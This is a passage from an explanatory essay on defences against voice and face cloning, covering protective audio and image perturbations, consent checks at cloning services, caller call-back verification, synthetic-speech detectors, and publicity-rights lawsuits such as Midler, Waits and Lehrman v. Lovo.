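These figures may not hold for clones. They cover every kind of abuse in the survey, including secretly filming someone undressing, which, unlike altering a photo, requires being nearby. Victims can also identify only the perpetrators they find out about. If a stranger in another country makes an image and keeps it private, the woman in it won't know to report it, so the share of strangers is probably too low. But a stranger needs some reason to choose her. Strangers presumably made most of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai, but an ordinary woman is more likely to interest someone who has met her.

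Someone who knows a woman rarely needs anything she posted to clone her face or voice. A partner has photos of her on his phone, and a colleague has been in meetings where he could have recorded her. A Lancaster girl with no social media accounts would still have been in the yearbook, one of the alleged sources of the photos. Even if she weren't in it, a boy in her class could have photographed her at lunch.

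So posting less would not have prevented the classmate case. It might have left fewer boys with a convenient picture of her, particularly boys at other schools who follow her account but never see her. It would have made no meaningful difference for the boys in her own class, whom the lawsuit is about.

### Withholding the mother's number

Advice to post less would be better if it focused on hiding context rather than the voice. To scam a mother with her daughter's voice, a caller has to know that the two are related and how to reach the mother. It also helps to know where the daughter is. Hiding any one of these can stop the scam as surely as hiding the voice, so a family can choose whichever is easiest to hide. A woman who teaches online can't hide her voice, but she can teach without revealing who her mother is.

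Context can make such a call more convincing. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) reports that when Sharon Brightwell, an American, got one in July 2025, her phone displayed her daughter's number and she then heard her daughter's familiar voice. Whoever arranged this needed both women's numbers and had to know they were related, on top of any recording. Money also lists personal details from social media among the scammers' tools, but gives no data on how often they use them.

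Withholding personal information has some of the same weaknesses as withholding voice samples. Scammers in 2018 needed very little of it, since they could target anyone who answers to "Grandma." Families also can't control much of this information. The fraudsters Gao describes get theirs through illegal channels, and an obituary in a local paper often names every surviving child. Changing a phone number is a nuisance, and the new one soon spreads.

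Unlike a recording of someone's voice, some personal information soon stops being useful to a scammer. A daughter's travel plans, for example, help only while she is away and hard to reach. If she posts her holiday pictures after she gets home, her friends just see them a few days later. Hiding her friends list and removing the tag that says "mum" are similarly minor inconveniences. These steps make the most sense as protection against scam phone calls, although nobody appears to have measured how many calls they prevent.

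Making her daughter's accounts private would probably not have stopped the scam call to Deborah Del Mastro. The voice she heard was mostly sobbing, so a generic recording might have worked nearly as well as a clone. Hiding the link between the two women had a slightly better chance of preventing the call, if the caller used that link to find her. According to CNN (2026), Del Mastro phoned her daughter only after sending the money, and the daughter answered right away. Phoning her before paying would have ended the scam, whatever the daughter had posted.

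### Who still gains

People with almost no public recordings gain the most from withholding them, because the first usable clip matters far more than the three-hundredth. A scammer who targets people in bulk would have real difficulty cloning a retired man whose voice is nowhere online and whose voicemail uses the standard greeting. He loses most of that protection if he lets his granddaughter post one video of him reminiscing. His neighbor, who has 300 videos on a gardening channel, gains nothing by skipping the next one.

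Young children are often in the retired man's position. Most recordings of a four-year-old come from a handful of adults, who can agree to share them only by private message. Most Irish parents already avoid public posts about their children, so they would have little to change. Children's voices and faces also change quickly, so a clip of a six-year-old won't help anyone imitate her at sixteen, though somebody could still misuse the clip itself. The protection weakens once a child is at school with classmates who have phones.

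A woman hiding from a violent ex-husband should stay out of public photos and videos, but cloning is a minor reason. He probably has years of her voice notes, so he can already clone her voice. He doesn't have her new address, and a face search could lead him to her through a group photo on her new employer's website. He might also clone her sister's voice and call a mutual friend to ask where she lives now. In that case, the risk would come from recordings of her relatives, which she can't control.

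### What withdrawal costs, and who pays

How much effort is a voice scam worth avoiding? The FBI's figures allow a rough upper estimate of the risk. In 2025 it logged 626 AI-related complaints about confidence and romance scams, the category that includes distress calls, and 1,764 about extortion, which may include fake kidnappings. Most of these complaints probably had nothing to do with a cloned relative, but suppose they all did. That makes 2,390 complaints among roughly 260 million American adults, or one for every 110,000. If only one victim in ten complains, the yearly risk is about 1 in 11,000. Multiplied by Del Mastro's loss of $5,400, this comes to

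$5,400 × 1/11,000 ≈ $0.49

a year for each adult. Even if withdrawing completely halved the risk, it would save about 25 cents a year.

The calculation covers only fraud, and it leaves out five hours of terror. It also averages over people whose risks differ enormously. Older victims lose more, and a person with a known enemy shouldn't use the average. Still, it gives a sense of proportion. Replacing a voicemail greeting is worth doing, and so is making an account private if strangers have no reason to see it. The best case for minimization is a decent one, because some of the steps take so little effort that a small benefit justifies them, and they also protect against burglars, stalkers and nosy employers. But the calculation gives almost no reason to turn down a conference talk for fear of voice cloning.

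Going further is hardest on people who need to be seen or heard. A freelance trainer finds clients through videos. A job applicant may have to accept a recorded interview. People who argue in public about local politics have to use their own names and often appear on camera. These people also gain the least from withdrawing, since they already have plenty of recordings online.

For girls, limiting photos often means giving up an ordinary part of school life. The image in the Union County case started as a softball photo, which the girls could have withheld only by staying out of the team picture. Advice to post less also invites people to ask a victim why she posted, or why she posed. Umbach and colleagues found that 30.9% of victims had neither reported the abuse nor told anyone about it. Shame is a common reason for silence in earlier research, and having visibly ignored advice to post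 less can only add to it. Umbach and colleagues also warn that teaching people not to send intimate pictures may fail because the practice is so normal in relationships, and avoiding ordinary photographs would be much harder.

Men in the survey reported altered sexual images more often than women did, 9.4% against 6.6%. But women who had suffered any of the kinds of abuse in the survey were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health. If people withdraw because they fear that harm, women will withdraw more. They would then lose work and company, even though withdrawing doesn't stop a partner or classmate from making the images.

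Schools and clubs can often reduce exposure more easily than the people in the pictures. A school can put its team photos behind a parents' login and leave surnames out of the captions. European data protection law already requires organizations to hold no more personal data than they need for their purpose. A girl could then appear in the softball team photo without strangers being able to find it by searching for her name, though her teammates and classmates would still have the picture.

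## Protected recordings, consent checks and caller verification

Few people can keep every recording of themselves away from everyone who might clone them, so the other defenses are designed for cases where an attacker has a sample. Protected recordings are meant to be hard to clone, consent checks are meant to stop companies from cloning people without permission, and caller verification is meant to make a finished clone less useful.

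### Recordings that clone badly

Researchers have written software that slightly changes a recording before its owner posts it. People still hear the same speaker, but a cloning system gets the voice wrong. The posted recording is

x′ = x + δ

where *x* is the original and *δ* is the added disturbance. The software keeps every value in *δ* below a limit, often about 3% of the loudest sound the file can hold.

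Random noise at that level does much less damage. A three-second clip with 16,000 measurements a second contains 48,000 numbers. Suppose, as a simplification, that each affects the embedding equally. Random noise raises some numbers and lowers others, so most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √48,000, or 219, times the effect of changing one number. Software built with knowledge of how the embedding works can choose whether to raise or lower each number so that all 48,000 effects add up. At the same loudness, its total effect is about 219 times that of random noise.

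AntiFake, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, uses this to shift a recording's embedding toward that of a speaker chosen for sounding very unlike the person. In the earlier two-number example, the embedding would move from (3, 4) toward (4, −3), and a clone built on it would score close to 0 against the real voice. The clone would still be a good synthetic voice, but it would sound like someone else.

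In *SafeSpeech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make the clone unusable as well. Their software alters a recording so that a system trained on it learns to produce something like noise. They fine-tuned a cloning system on one audiobook reader's speech, with and without protection. Protection lowered the clone's similarity to the reader from 0.604 to 0.204 and raised the word error rate from 24% to almost 100%. Random noise lowered similarity only to 0.472. AntiFake lowered it to 0.254, but the resulting clones were easier to understand, with a word error rate of 49%.

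The protection also worked on systems it was not designed for. It cut the similarity score of F5-TTS's zero-shot clones from 0.885 to 0.094. It was less effective against FishSpeech, whose clones of protected speech still averaged 0.301, above the 0.25 threshold the team uses to count a voice as cloned.

Eighty people rated the sound quality of some of the clones out of five. Clones from ordinary recordings averaged 4.68 and clones from protected ones 1.07. When the listeners heard the protected recordings themselves, 98% of their answers matched them to the right speaker, but they rated the naturalness at only 3.19. That may be good enough for a social media post, but Paul Lehrman could hardly sell an audiobook that sounded like that. AttackVC, a gentler method from 2021, left recordings sounding much more natural but lowered the similarity of fine-tuned clones only to 0.525.

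Few people will run protective software on every clip they post, so platforms would probably have to run it at upload, where speed matters. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) describes a method that takes one to two seconds per clip. In the same tests, AntiFake took between 2.6 and 43 seconds, depending on its settings.

### What happens when somebody removes the protection

An attacker whose first clone sounds wrong may suspect that the recording is protected and try to clean it. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three protections survive cleaning, using six cloning systems and 25 speakers. The study started with 739 clones made from unprotected speech that at least one of two voice checkers had accepted as the real person. The table gives the share that one of the checkers accepted after the speech was protected, and after the protected speech was cleaned in two different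 ways.

| Protection | No cleaning | Best existing cleaning tool | New tool by Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% | 40% | 66% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73% | 75% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66% | 72% |

Even the first column overstates how well the protections would work in practice, because in most of these tests the protecting software had full knowledge of the attacker's cloning system. Someone posting a video can't know which system a stranger will later use on it. AntiFake lacked full knowledge of two of the six systems, and for those the checker accepted 43% and 33% of the clones without any cleaning. For the other four, it accepted between 2% and 6%.

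Even when the team gave AttackVC full access to the new cleaning tool to design around, the second voice checker still accepted more than 80% of the clones. *TTS-Guard* (2026), a paper about proving whose model produced a clone, reports that the same tool cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%.

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), however, tested several protections on 18 openly available cloning systems and found that SafeSpeech disrupted most of the systems. Running the protected speech through an ordinary noise-removal program helped the cloners only slightly. SafeSpeech also did well in its developers' own test against the tool in the table's middle column, with similarity rising only to 0.227. Fan and colleagues did not test SafeSpeech, so it is unclear whether their new tool would defeat it.

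Its developers' other results are less reassuring than their summary. Saving protected speech as an MP3 raised the similarity of the clones to 0.261, and noise removal raised it to 0.284. Both are above the team's threshold of 0.25, although much of the speech was still garbled. *Silence-the-Mimic* reports that clones made from its protected speech failed voice checks more than 90% of the time after four common kinds of audio processing. Fan and colleagues consider simple processing of this type a poor way to remove protection, so withstanding it is a fairly easy test.

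*SceneGuard* (2025) argues that protective changes too small to hear are inherently fragile because ordinary processing easily destroys them. It proposes adding audible background noise that suits the scene of the recording. This noise may well survive processing better, but every listener has to put up with it.

### Protected pictures

Pictures can carry the same kind of disturbance, and most go through some processing before anybody tries to clone them, for example when a phone compresses them, a website shrinks them or a friend takes a screenshot. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested eight protections for face photos in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* They applied moderate compression and then resizing, as a website might, and compared the fakes made from protected photos with those made from ordinary ones. On their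 scale, 1 means the two fakes are identical and the protection had no effect.

The four protections against software that makes a photo talk scored 0.47 to 0.54 before processing and 0.65 to 0.71 afterwards. The developers of DF-RAP, a protection against edited faces, designed it to withstand compression by social networks, but its score rose from 0.51 to 0.88. FaceLock held up best, rising only from 0.52 to 0.60. FaceShield started at 0.87, so it had little protection to lose.

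Researchers claim better results for newer protections. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) reports that its protection survives compression, blur and added noise. But Sun, Lan and colleagues found that resizing and compression together do the most damage to protections, and they warn that testing one change at a time overstates their strength. *Fragile by Design* (2025) examines photo protections meant to spoil models fine-tuned on one person. It finds that most leave visible marks, such as stripes, and that cleaning the photos can remove the protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues report that general-purpose image models can undo six protection schemes, and that stronger models do it better.

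Li, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, assume that attackers will try to clean a protected photo, so they add a second hidden mark that breaks when someone does. A company running an image generator could check for the broken mark and refuse to make the picture, but nobody makes that check when someone runs a generator on a home computer.

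### The attacker can wait

The most serious objection to protected recordings is that someone can copy one and wait for software that defeats the protection, which better engineering doesn't prevent. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) made this objection to tools that alter photos so that face recognition fails. People who post altered photos can't change the copies others have made, but anyone with a copy can keep trying newer software. The alteration therefore has to defeat every system that anyone builds for as long as the face stays recognizable.

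Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that new recognition systems can defeat existing photo protection. Their example was Fawkes, a photo-altering tool released in July 2020 that people had downloaded more than 500,000 times. By March 2021, a new recognition system called MagFace could recognize people despite the alterations, though it wasn't designed to defeat Fawkes. A stronger version of Fawkes came out the next month, but it couldn't protect photos that were already online. The researchers simulated a user who had protected half their photos with each version. The recognition system that the new version targets failed on 100% of pictures when all the photos had the new protection, but on only 6% with the mixture.

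A better disturbance protects future recordings but leaves earlier ones as vulnerable as they were, so defenders cannot keep catching up with attackers as they would in an arms race.

Voice cloning has the same asymmetry, and its developers are working against the protections, though not necessarily on purpose. Jin and colleagues treat a cloning system's failure on protected speech as a weakness, like failure on noisy speech, and urge developers to build systems that handle both. A company that only wants good clones from noisy recordings, such as those made in restaurants, may end up with software that also works on speech protected by SafeSpeech.

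Waiting is a drawback for a scammer who is going through a list of families and wants money quickly. If a protected clip yields a garbled clone, that scammer might move on to someone else. The objection that attackers can wait matters much more for a politician, or for a narrator whose voice a company could sell for decades.

The tests also leave out the simplest way around the protection, which is to use an unprotected recording. Both Fan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't get one. But an ex-husband with two years of voice notes already has unprotected recordings, and a stranger can phone and record the answer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photo online could greatly weaken the protection of all the others. The problem is worse for cloning, because the software needs only one unprotected clip. The woman with forty scattered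 clips would have to protect every one, including her cousin's wedding video, which she doesn't control.

### Asking for consent before cloning

Commercial cloning services are well placed to prevent misuse because customers have to give them the voice sample. In March 2025 the American consumer organization Consumer Reports published a test of six services: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reports that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. The testers used existing audio of a colleague. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, the company that Lehrman and Sage are suing, asked the testers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right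 to clone the voice.

A consent checkbox relies on the word of the person whose honesty is in question. It may help in court afterwards, but it doesn't distinguish a narrator cloning his own voice from someone else cloning it. Descript went further and required Consumer Reports' testers to record themselves reading a consent statement, though Consumer Reports thought even this would be easy to bypass.

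Consumer Reports wants every service to require a unique consent statement for each request, so that an old recording can't be reused, and to watermark the audio it generates, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). Consumer Reports also argues that companies with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer protection law. Its test of six services is more than a year and a half old, and any of them may have changed its procedure since.

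Video services use similar checks, such as the live recording that ByteDance requires for avatars. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, users could opt in by recording themselves once and choosing who could put them in a video. These checks work fairly well against someone who uploads a stranger's picture to a well-run service.

Some image generators also block prompts that contain the names of famous people. This makes sense for a public figure like Josh Shapiro, whose face a model may have learned from captioned press photos. A classmate making a fake of a schoolgirl can get around the block by uploading her picture, without ever typing her name.

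Other companies look for clones after they are published. In October 2025 YouTube opened a likeness detection tool to creators in its partner program. Creators supply identity documents and a short video of their face, and YouTube lists videos in which that face seems to appear so they can ask for removal. This suits people with large audiences, who would otherwise have to search for fakes themselves. It is of little use against fakes shared in group chats, as those of classmates often are. A tool that searches for faces will also miss a cloned voice played over somebody else's pictures, which is the form a stolen narration would take on YouTube.

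### Blocking a voice on request

A service could also keep a list of people who have asked it never to clone them. The simplest design compares each incoming sample with the voices on the list and rejects close matches. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 15 blocked speakers, replacing any sample that seemed to match one of them with another voice. The clones' similarity to the blocked speakers fell from 0.90 to 0.64, but similarity for permitted speakers also fell, from 0.89 to 0.68, so the filter degraded their clones almost as much.

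Longer lists make this worse. If a matcher confuses 1 pair of strangers in 1,000 and the list has 10,000 people on it, a customer who wants to clone their own voice will match ten of them on average, so the service would turn away practically everyone. A matcher that confuses one pair in a million would turn away about 1% of honest customers. Someone who only sounds like David Greene would be among the most likely to be refused.

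A filter also sits outside the model, so anyone who runs the model without it avoids the check. Researchers have therefore tried to change the model itself. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* introduced this approach in 2025 for zero-shot systems, which can copy voices absent from their training data. Deleting a person's recordings from that data would therefore not prevent copying. The researchers retrained the model to produce a random voice when given a sample of a blocked person's speech, and to copy everyone else as before. They used a random voice because a fixed disguise, such as always raising the pitch, would be easy to reverse.

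Lertpetchpun and colleagues applied a version of this to another system, with 1, 15 and 100 blocked speakers, and it worked for up to 15. With several people on the list, they couldn't reliably stop a request for one blocked person's voice from producing speech that sounded like another blocked person. People whose recordings were in the training data, as a prolific audiobook reader's might be, were harder to block than people whose recordings were not.

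Far more than fifteen people might ask to be blocked. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. It changes signals inside the model while the model generates speech, suppressing those that carry a blocked person's identity and leaving rhythm and emotion alone. Adding a person therefore takes little work, and it worked for people both inside and outside the training data. The drawback, as Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out, is that the method depends on a company controlling the server.

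All these designs require people to know which companies to ask. People presumably also have to give each company a recording of their voice, even though they are worried about it being cloned.

### Models that anyone can download

Every check described so far relies on a company, or at least its model, to block unwanted cloning. Someone who downloads a model can run the whole system on their own computer, with no account, no consent form and no one to receive an opt-out. They can also leave out any filter that comes with the software. The advantage of retraining a model to unlearn a voice is that copies of the model keep the change, but anyone who has already downloaded the earlier version can keep using it.

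Many such models are already available. Jin and colleagues tested 18 openly available cloning systems in their main comparison and had them read scripts from real robocalls in cloned voices. The systems got somewhat more words wrong than on ordinary sentences but could otherwise read the scripts. Commercial services vary too. The overview of Mistral's cloning service says the service can copy "any voice" and does not mention proof of consent.

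Consent checks are still useful because many people who make harmful clones aren't determined or skilled, and some will stop if the first three websites refuse. A commercial service also has customer records that a court can ask for. The checks do little to stop an experienced gang of phone scammers, but they help the narrator most, because customers and judges can hold a business to its procedures if it sells cloned voices openly.

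### Calling back

A scammer can't use a cloned voice to get money from relatives who won't send it just because they recognize the voice. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a US Senate panel in 2023 that he had nearly paid. A caller who sounded like his son said in tears that he had hit a pregnant woman with his car and was in jail. A man claiming to be the son's lawyer then asked for money. "I'm in action mode," Schildhorn said of his state of mind, according to Axios. His real son called before he could send anything. Deborah Del Mastro also learned that she had been deceived, but only after she had paid.

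Neither parent noticed anything wrong with the voice, and both learned the truth by talking to the real person over a separate connection. Hanging up and dialing a known number is good advice because it works equally well against a bad clone and a perfect one. Other tests become less reliable as cloning software improves. For example, people sometimes suggest asking a caller on video to turn sideways, because crude face clones distort in profile, but newer software already estimates the side of a face from one portrait.

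The parent has to place the call, because scammers can fake the number on the screen, as they did with Sharon Brightwell. The parent must also use a number from their own contacts, not one the caller provides. Calling back fails if the real daughter is on a plane or has her phone on silent. A kidnapper can forbid the parent to hang up, so somebody else in the room may have to make the call, or the parent can text one of the daughter's colleagues from another phone.

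Families can also agree on a secret word, as the FBI suggested in its 2024 notice. This is free and works even when the real person can't be reached. But years may pass before anyone needs the word, and a frightened 80-year-old may forget it or accept a sobbing caller's excuse for not knowing it. Asking about an experience shared with the real person is easier because it needs no preparation. "What did Dad drop at your wedding?" would stop a stranger if the video isn't online, but not an ex-husband who was there.

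The evidence for this advice is a handful of stories and common sense. Nobody seems to have compared families who agreed on a code word with families who didn't. Fraud statistics can't show whether the advice works, because a mother who avoids a scam by phoning her daughter has lost nothing and will probably never file a complaint. Since the advice takes so little effort to follow, weak evidence is enough to justify it.

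Companies can go further by requiring employees to call a number from the staff directory before paying any large sum. On the Arup video call, each fake colleague made the others more convincing, but this rule would have protected against all of them. It also lets junior employees check a request without having to tell a senior executive that they doubt the executive is real.

### When a machine is listening

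A cloned voice can fool a bank's voice login as one fooled Schildhorn, but the software gets no call from the real person to reveal the fraud. Fan and colleagues note that clones have already deceived identity checks at banks and government agencies. In their experiment, 739 of 750 clones of unprotected speech got past at least one of two voice checkers. Those were research systems, and commercial ones may be stricter. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, which used much older cloning software, clones made from real recordings rarely got past Microsoft's service.

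A bank can protect all its customers from cloned-voice logins by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity. OpenAI recommended this in March 2024, when it announced a tool that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech. Individual customers can protect themselves by asking their bank to turn off voice login and verify them with an app or a security key instead.

Automatic detectors try to answer a different question, namely whether a recording is synthetic at all. Researchers usually rate them by the equal error rate. A detector gives each recording a score, and moving the cut-off makes it miss fewer fakes but accuse more real speakers, or the reverse. The equal error rate is the error at the cut-off where the two rates are the same. Guessing would give 50%. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on 300 real recordings and 300 clones from each of their 18 systems. For some of the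 systems, the middle result of the nine was:

| Cloning system | Median equal error rate |
|---|---|
| OZSpeech | 0.7% |
| OpenVoice | 3.3% |
| XTTS-v2 | 5.0% |
| F5-TTS | 12.3% |
| MaskGCT | 22.0% |
| CosyVoice | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 41.3% |

A detector's accuracy depends mostly on which software the scammer used, which the person answering the phone can't know. Retraining a detector on the latest fakes makes it more accurate on those but can make it less accurate on other recordings, as Nguyen and colleagues found with voices made from photographs.

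These were laboratory recordings, and error rates on real phone calls could be quite different. Jin and colleagues found that simulating a phone line distorted cloned speech more than most kinds of compression did. Phone lines remove higher frequencies, which may include some of the traces detectors rely on. They also make real voices sound less natural, so detectors could both miss more clones and flag more real voices. A company that advertises 99% accuracy should have to disclose which cloning systems and what kind of phone line it tested.

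Even a good detector would struggle on a family's phone, because almost all calls from relatives are real. Suppose that 1 such call in 10,000 is a clone and that the detector is wrong 5% of the time either way. In 10,000 calls it will probably catch the clone, but it will also accuse about

9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

real relatives. Only about one warning in 500 would be right, and most people would switch the thing off within a month. With an error rate of 0.7%, there would still be about 70 false alarms for every clone.

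A bank's call center could tolerate more false alarms if staff used the detector only to decide which customers to call back. Each false alarm would then take a few minutes to resolve.

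## Publicity and personality rights

Once a clone exists, the person copied can sue whoever made or sold it. Judges and legislators developed most of the law they can use before the technology existed, for photographs, posters and human impressionists.

In the United States the main claim is the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. State law defines this right, and its scope varies by state. Germany, China and many other countries recognize a broader personality right that protects image, voice and reputation as parts of the person, so someone can rely on it even if nobody made money from the copy.

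American publicity rights began with a case about someone who was not famous. A flour company put the face of a New York teenager, Abigail Roberson, on 25,000 posters without asking her. She lost in the state's highest court in 1902, but the outcry led legislators to pass a statute the next year, now sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. The phrase "right of publicity" dates from a 1953 case about baseball cards, in which the judges treated a famous face as something its owner could license. This licensing view has dominated since, which is why the right now works best for people who could have sold their likeness.

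The right of publicity overlaps with several other rights. It would best fit the complaint of a popular audiobook's narrator whose voice a company cloned to recommend a mattress, because that complaint is about the copying of a voice. Copyright protects the audiobook recording, which the publisher often owns, and the ad doesn't play any of it. Trademark law protects signs that identify who stands behind a product, and few mattress buyers would recognize the narrator's voice. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and recommending a mattress wouldn't damage the narrator's. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI, a claim that doesn't depend on anyone copying his face or voice.

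### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win a right-of-publicity claim in California, a plaintiff must usually show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, gained an advantage from it, lacked consent and caused harm. Identity covers more than a name or a face. In 1992 a federal appeals court let Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an ad that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board.

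California also has a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, that prohibits knowingly using someone's voice or likeness in products or advertising without consent. It sets a minimum award of $750 and makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees. New York's sections 50 and 51 are narrower because they apply only to uses for advertising or trade, which Tushnet reads as essentially advertising. Plaintiffs there have one year to sue.

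Free expression is the main defense to a publicity claim. A filmmaker can portray a real person without permission, and a newspaper can print a senator's photograph. California courts ask whether a work adds enough creative material to be more than a likeness, and section 3344 exempts news, public affairs and political campaigns. New York judges make similar exceptions for newsworthy matters. A politician cloned in a rival's campaign ad therefore has a weak publicity claim, at least in those states.

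A lawsuit against the music generator Suno is testing how far the defense extends. The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery sued the company in August 2026, alleging that it exploits artists' identities. Suno argues that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The argument has some force, since anyone may ask a session guitarist for "something like Jason Isbell", but it is weaker for a subscription service that can imitate far more artists than one guitarist could.

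In November the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the denial came a day after 16 more artists joined the suit with an amended complaint, and that the judge denied the motion "in light of the new filing". A motion to dismiss is normally moot once the plaintiffs have replaced the complaint it targets. The free-speech argument is still undecided.

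### Bette Midler and Tom Waits

In the mid-1980s Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her agent refused. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, a former backing singer of Midler's, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who knew Midler thought the voice was hers.

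A federal appeals court ruled for Midler in 1988, even though she had no copyright claim because the song wasn't hers and Ford hadn't used her recording. The court reasoned that a voice is more personal than any work an author creates. It held that a company commits a tort in California if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

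She won only under judge-made law. Her claim under section 3344 failed because the statute covers only use of the plaintiff's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

Tom Waits had a stronger case on the facts. He refused on principle to do commercials, and a 1988 radio ad for Frito-Lay's Doritos was inspired by "Step Right Up", his song making fun of advertising. The ad agency hired a musician who had been performing Waits's songs for years. Its own lawyer warned that Waits might well sue, and Frito-Lay ran the ad after the agency agreed to cover any liability. The jury gave Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld both in 1992.

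The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the fair price of his services and $200,000 for injury to his feelings, so an American plaintiff can recover more than a lost fee. But he could prove that injury so well because the public knew what he thought of advertising.

Both rulings came from federal judges interpreting California law, which California's own courts can read differently.

### Lehrman v. Lovo, claim by claim

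Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought 16 claims against Lovo, which had paid them $1,200 and $400 for their recordings. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) decided which claims could go forward. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling shows what the law would give them if they proved it.

The contract claim survived. Before delivering anything, Lehrman had asked in a chat message for a guarantee that Lovo's representative would use the scripts only for the research project, and he had received one. Lovo argued that this wasn't a valid written contract, partly because its people had used screen names. Oetken thought a screen name could serve as a signature and that the messages contained the essential terms.

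The trademark claim failed even though Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark, including the voice of someone who isn't a celebrity. Lovo sold the voices themselves, and customers rented "Kyle Snow" because they wanted that voice, not because they thought Lehrman was vouching for the software. Giving actors a trademark in the thing they sell would also let them sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. The false advertising claim failed as well, since Lovo openly marketed the voices as clones and the federal statute doesn't cover false statements about licensing.

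Oetken let Sage proceed with her copyright claim that Lovo had played part of her actual recording to investors and on YouTube. He dismissed the claim about training Lovo's model because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training is, but he let them try again. He permanently dismissed the claim that mattered most for cloning, that the clones themselves were infringing copies.

Copyright protects the particular sounds captured in a recording. The American statute expressly lets anyone make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely, which is why cover bands don't need the original singer's consent. The actors argued that Lovo's software reproduced their pitch, breathiness, cadence and many other qualities. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) quotes Oetken's reply that they were asking for "copyright protection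 for their voices qua voices". Such protection might not help actors much, because copyrights can be sold and a voice actor who needs money might sign one away with the first job.

That left sections 50 and 51. Lovo argued that because New York had passed a law in 2021 on digital replicas of dead performers, living people must have no such protection. Oetken thought the legislators had added the dead because the living were already protected. Lovo also argued that Kyle Snow was a fictional character. Oetken called this a loophole that would defeat the statute, since anyone could copy a voice and give it a new name.

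New York's one-year limit looked like Lovo's best defense, because the actors sued about four years after making their recordings. But the clock restarts when a defendant republishes the material, and Skadden notes that Lovo's model was arguably copying the voices again each time a customer used it.

These claims might not have paid much. Tushnet doubts that selling the clone, unlike using it in Lovo's tutorials and promotions, counts as a use in advertising or trade. If she is right, the actors could recover only for the promotional uses, but most of their loss comes from customers who rent the clone instead of hiring them.

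Oetken also allowed a claim under New York's consumer protection laws to proceed, on the theory that Lovo sold customers commercial rights it didn't have. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, the fraud claim failed because it repeated the contract claim, and the claims for unjust enrichment and conversion (a civil form of theft) failed because the publicity statute displaced them.

The actors filed a new complaint three weeks after the ruling. Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the complaint's copyright claim about training, and the parties agreed to extend the deadline for gathering evidence to May 2026, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on May 27, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee sells what the company owns to pay its creditors, and lawsuits against the company stop.

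Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). That would leave about $227,000 before the trustee's and lawyers' fees. Lehrman and Sage sued on behalf of all the actors whose voices Lovo used without permission, and Lovo advertised that it built its software with thousands of voices. If 1,000 of those actors split that money equally, each would get about $227, less than Lovo paid Sage for the recording.

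### Judgments abroad

German courts were protecting voices from human imitators by 1989, when a Hamburg appeal court ruled against radio advertising that mimicked the late comedian Heinz Erhardt. In August 2025 a Berlin regional court applied the same reasoning to an AI-generated voice, in a case brought by Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German. A YouTuber had used a synthetic version of Lehmann's voice in two political videos that also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The YouTuber said he had obtained the voice legitimately from a software provider and that the videos were satire.

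The court rejected both arguments. Viewers recognized the voice, as some comments showed, and could think Lehmann had agreed to its use. Satire didn't excuse the use because the joke had nothing to do with Lehmann, and the YouTuber used his voice to attract viewers to the videos and the shop. The judges ordered the YouTuber to pay what they estimated a license would have cost, €2,000 a video, or €4,000 in all.

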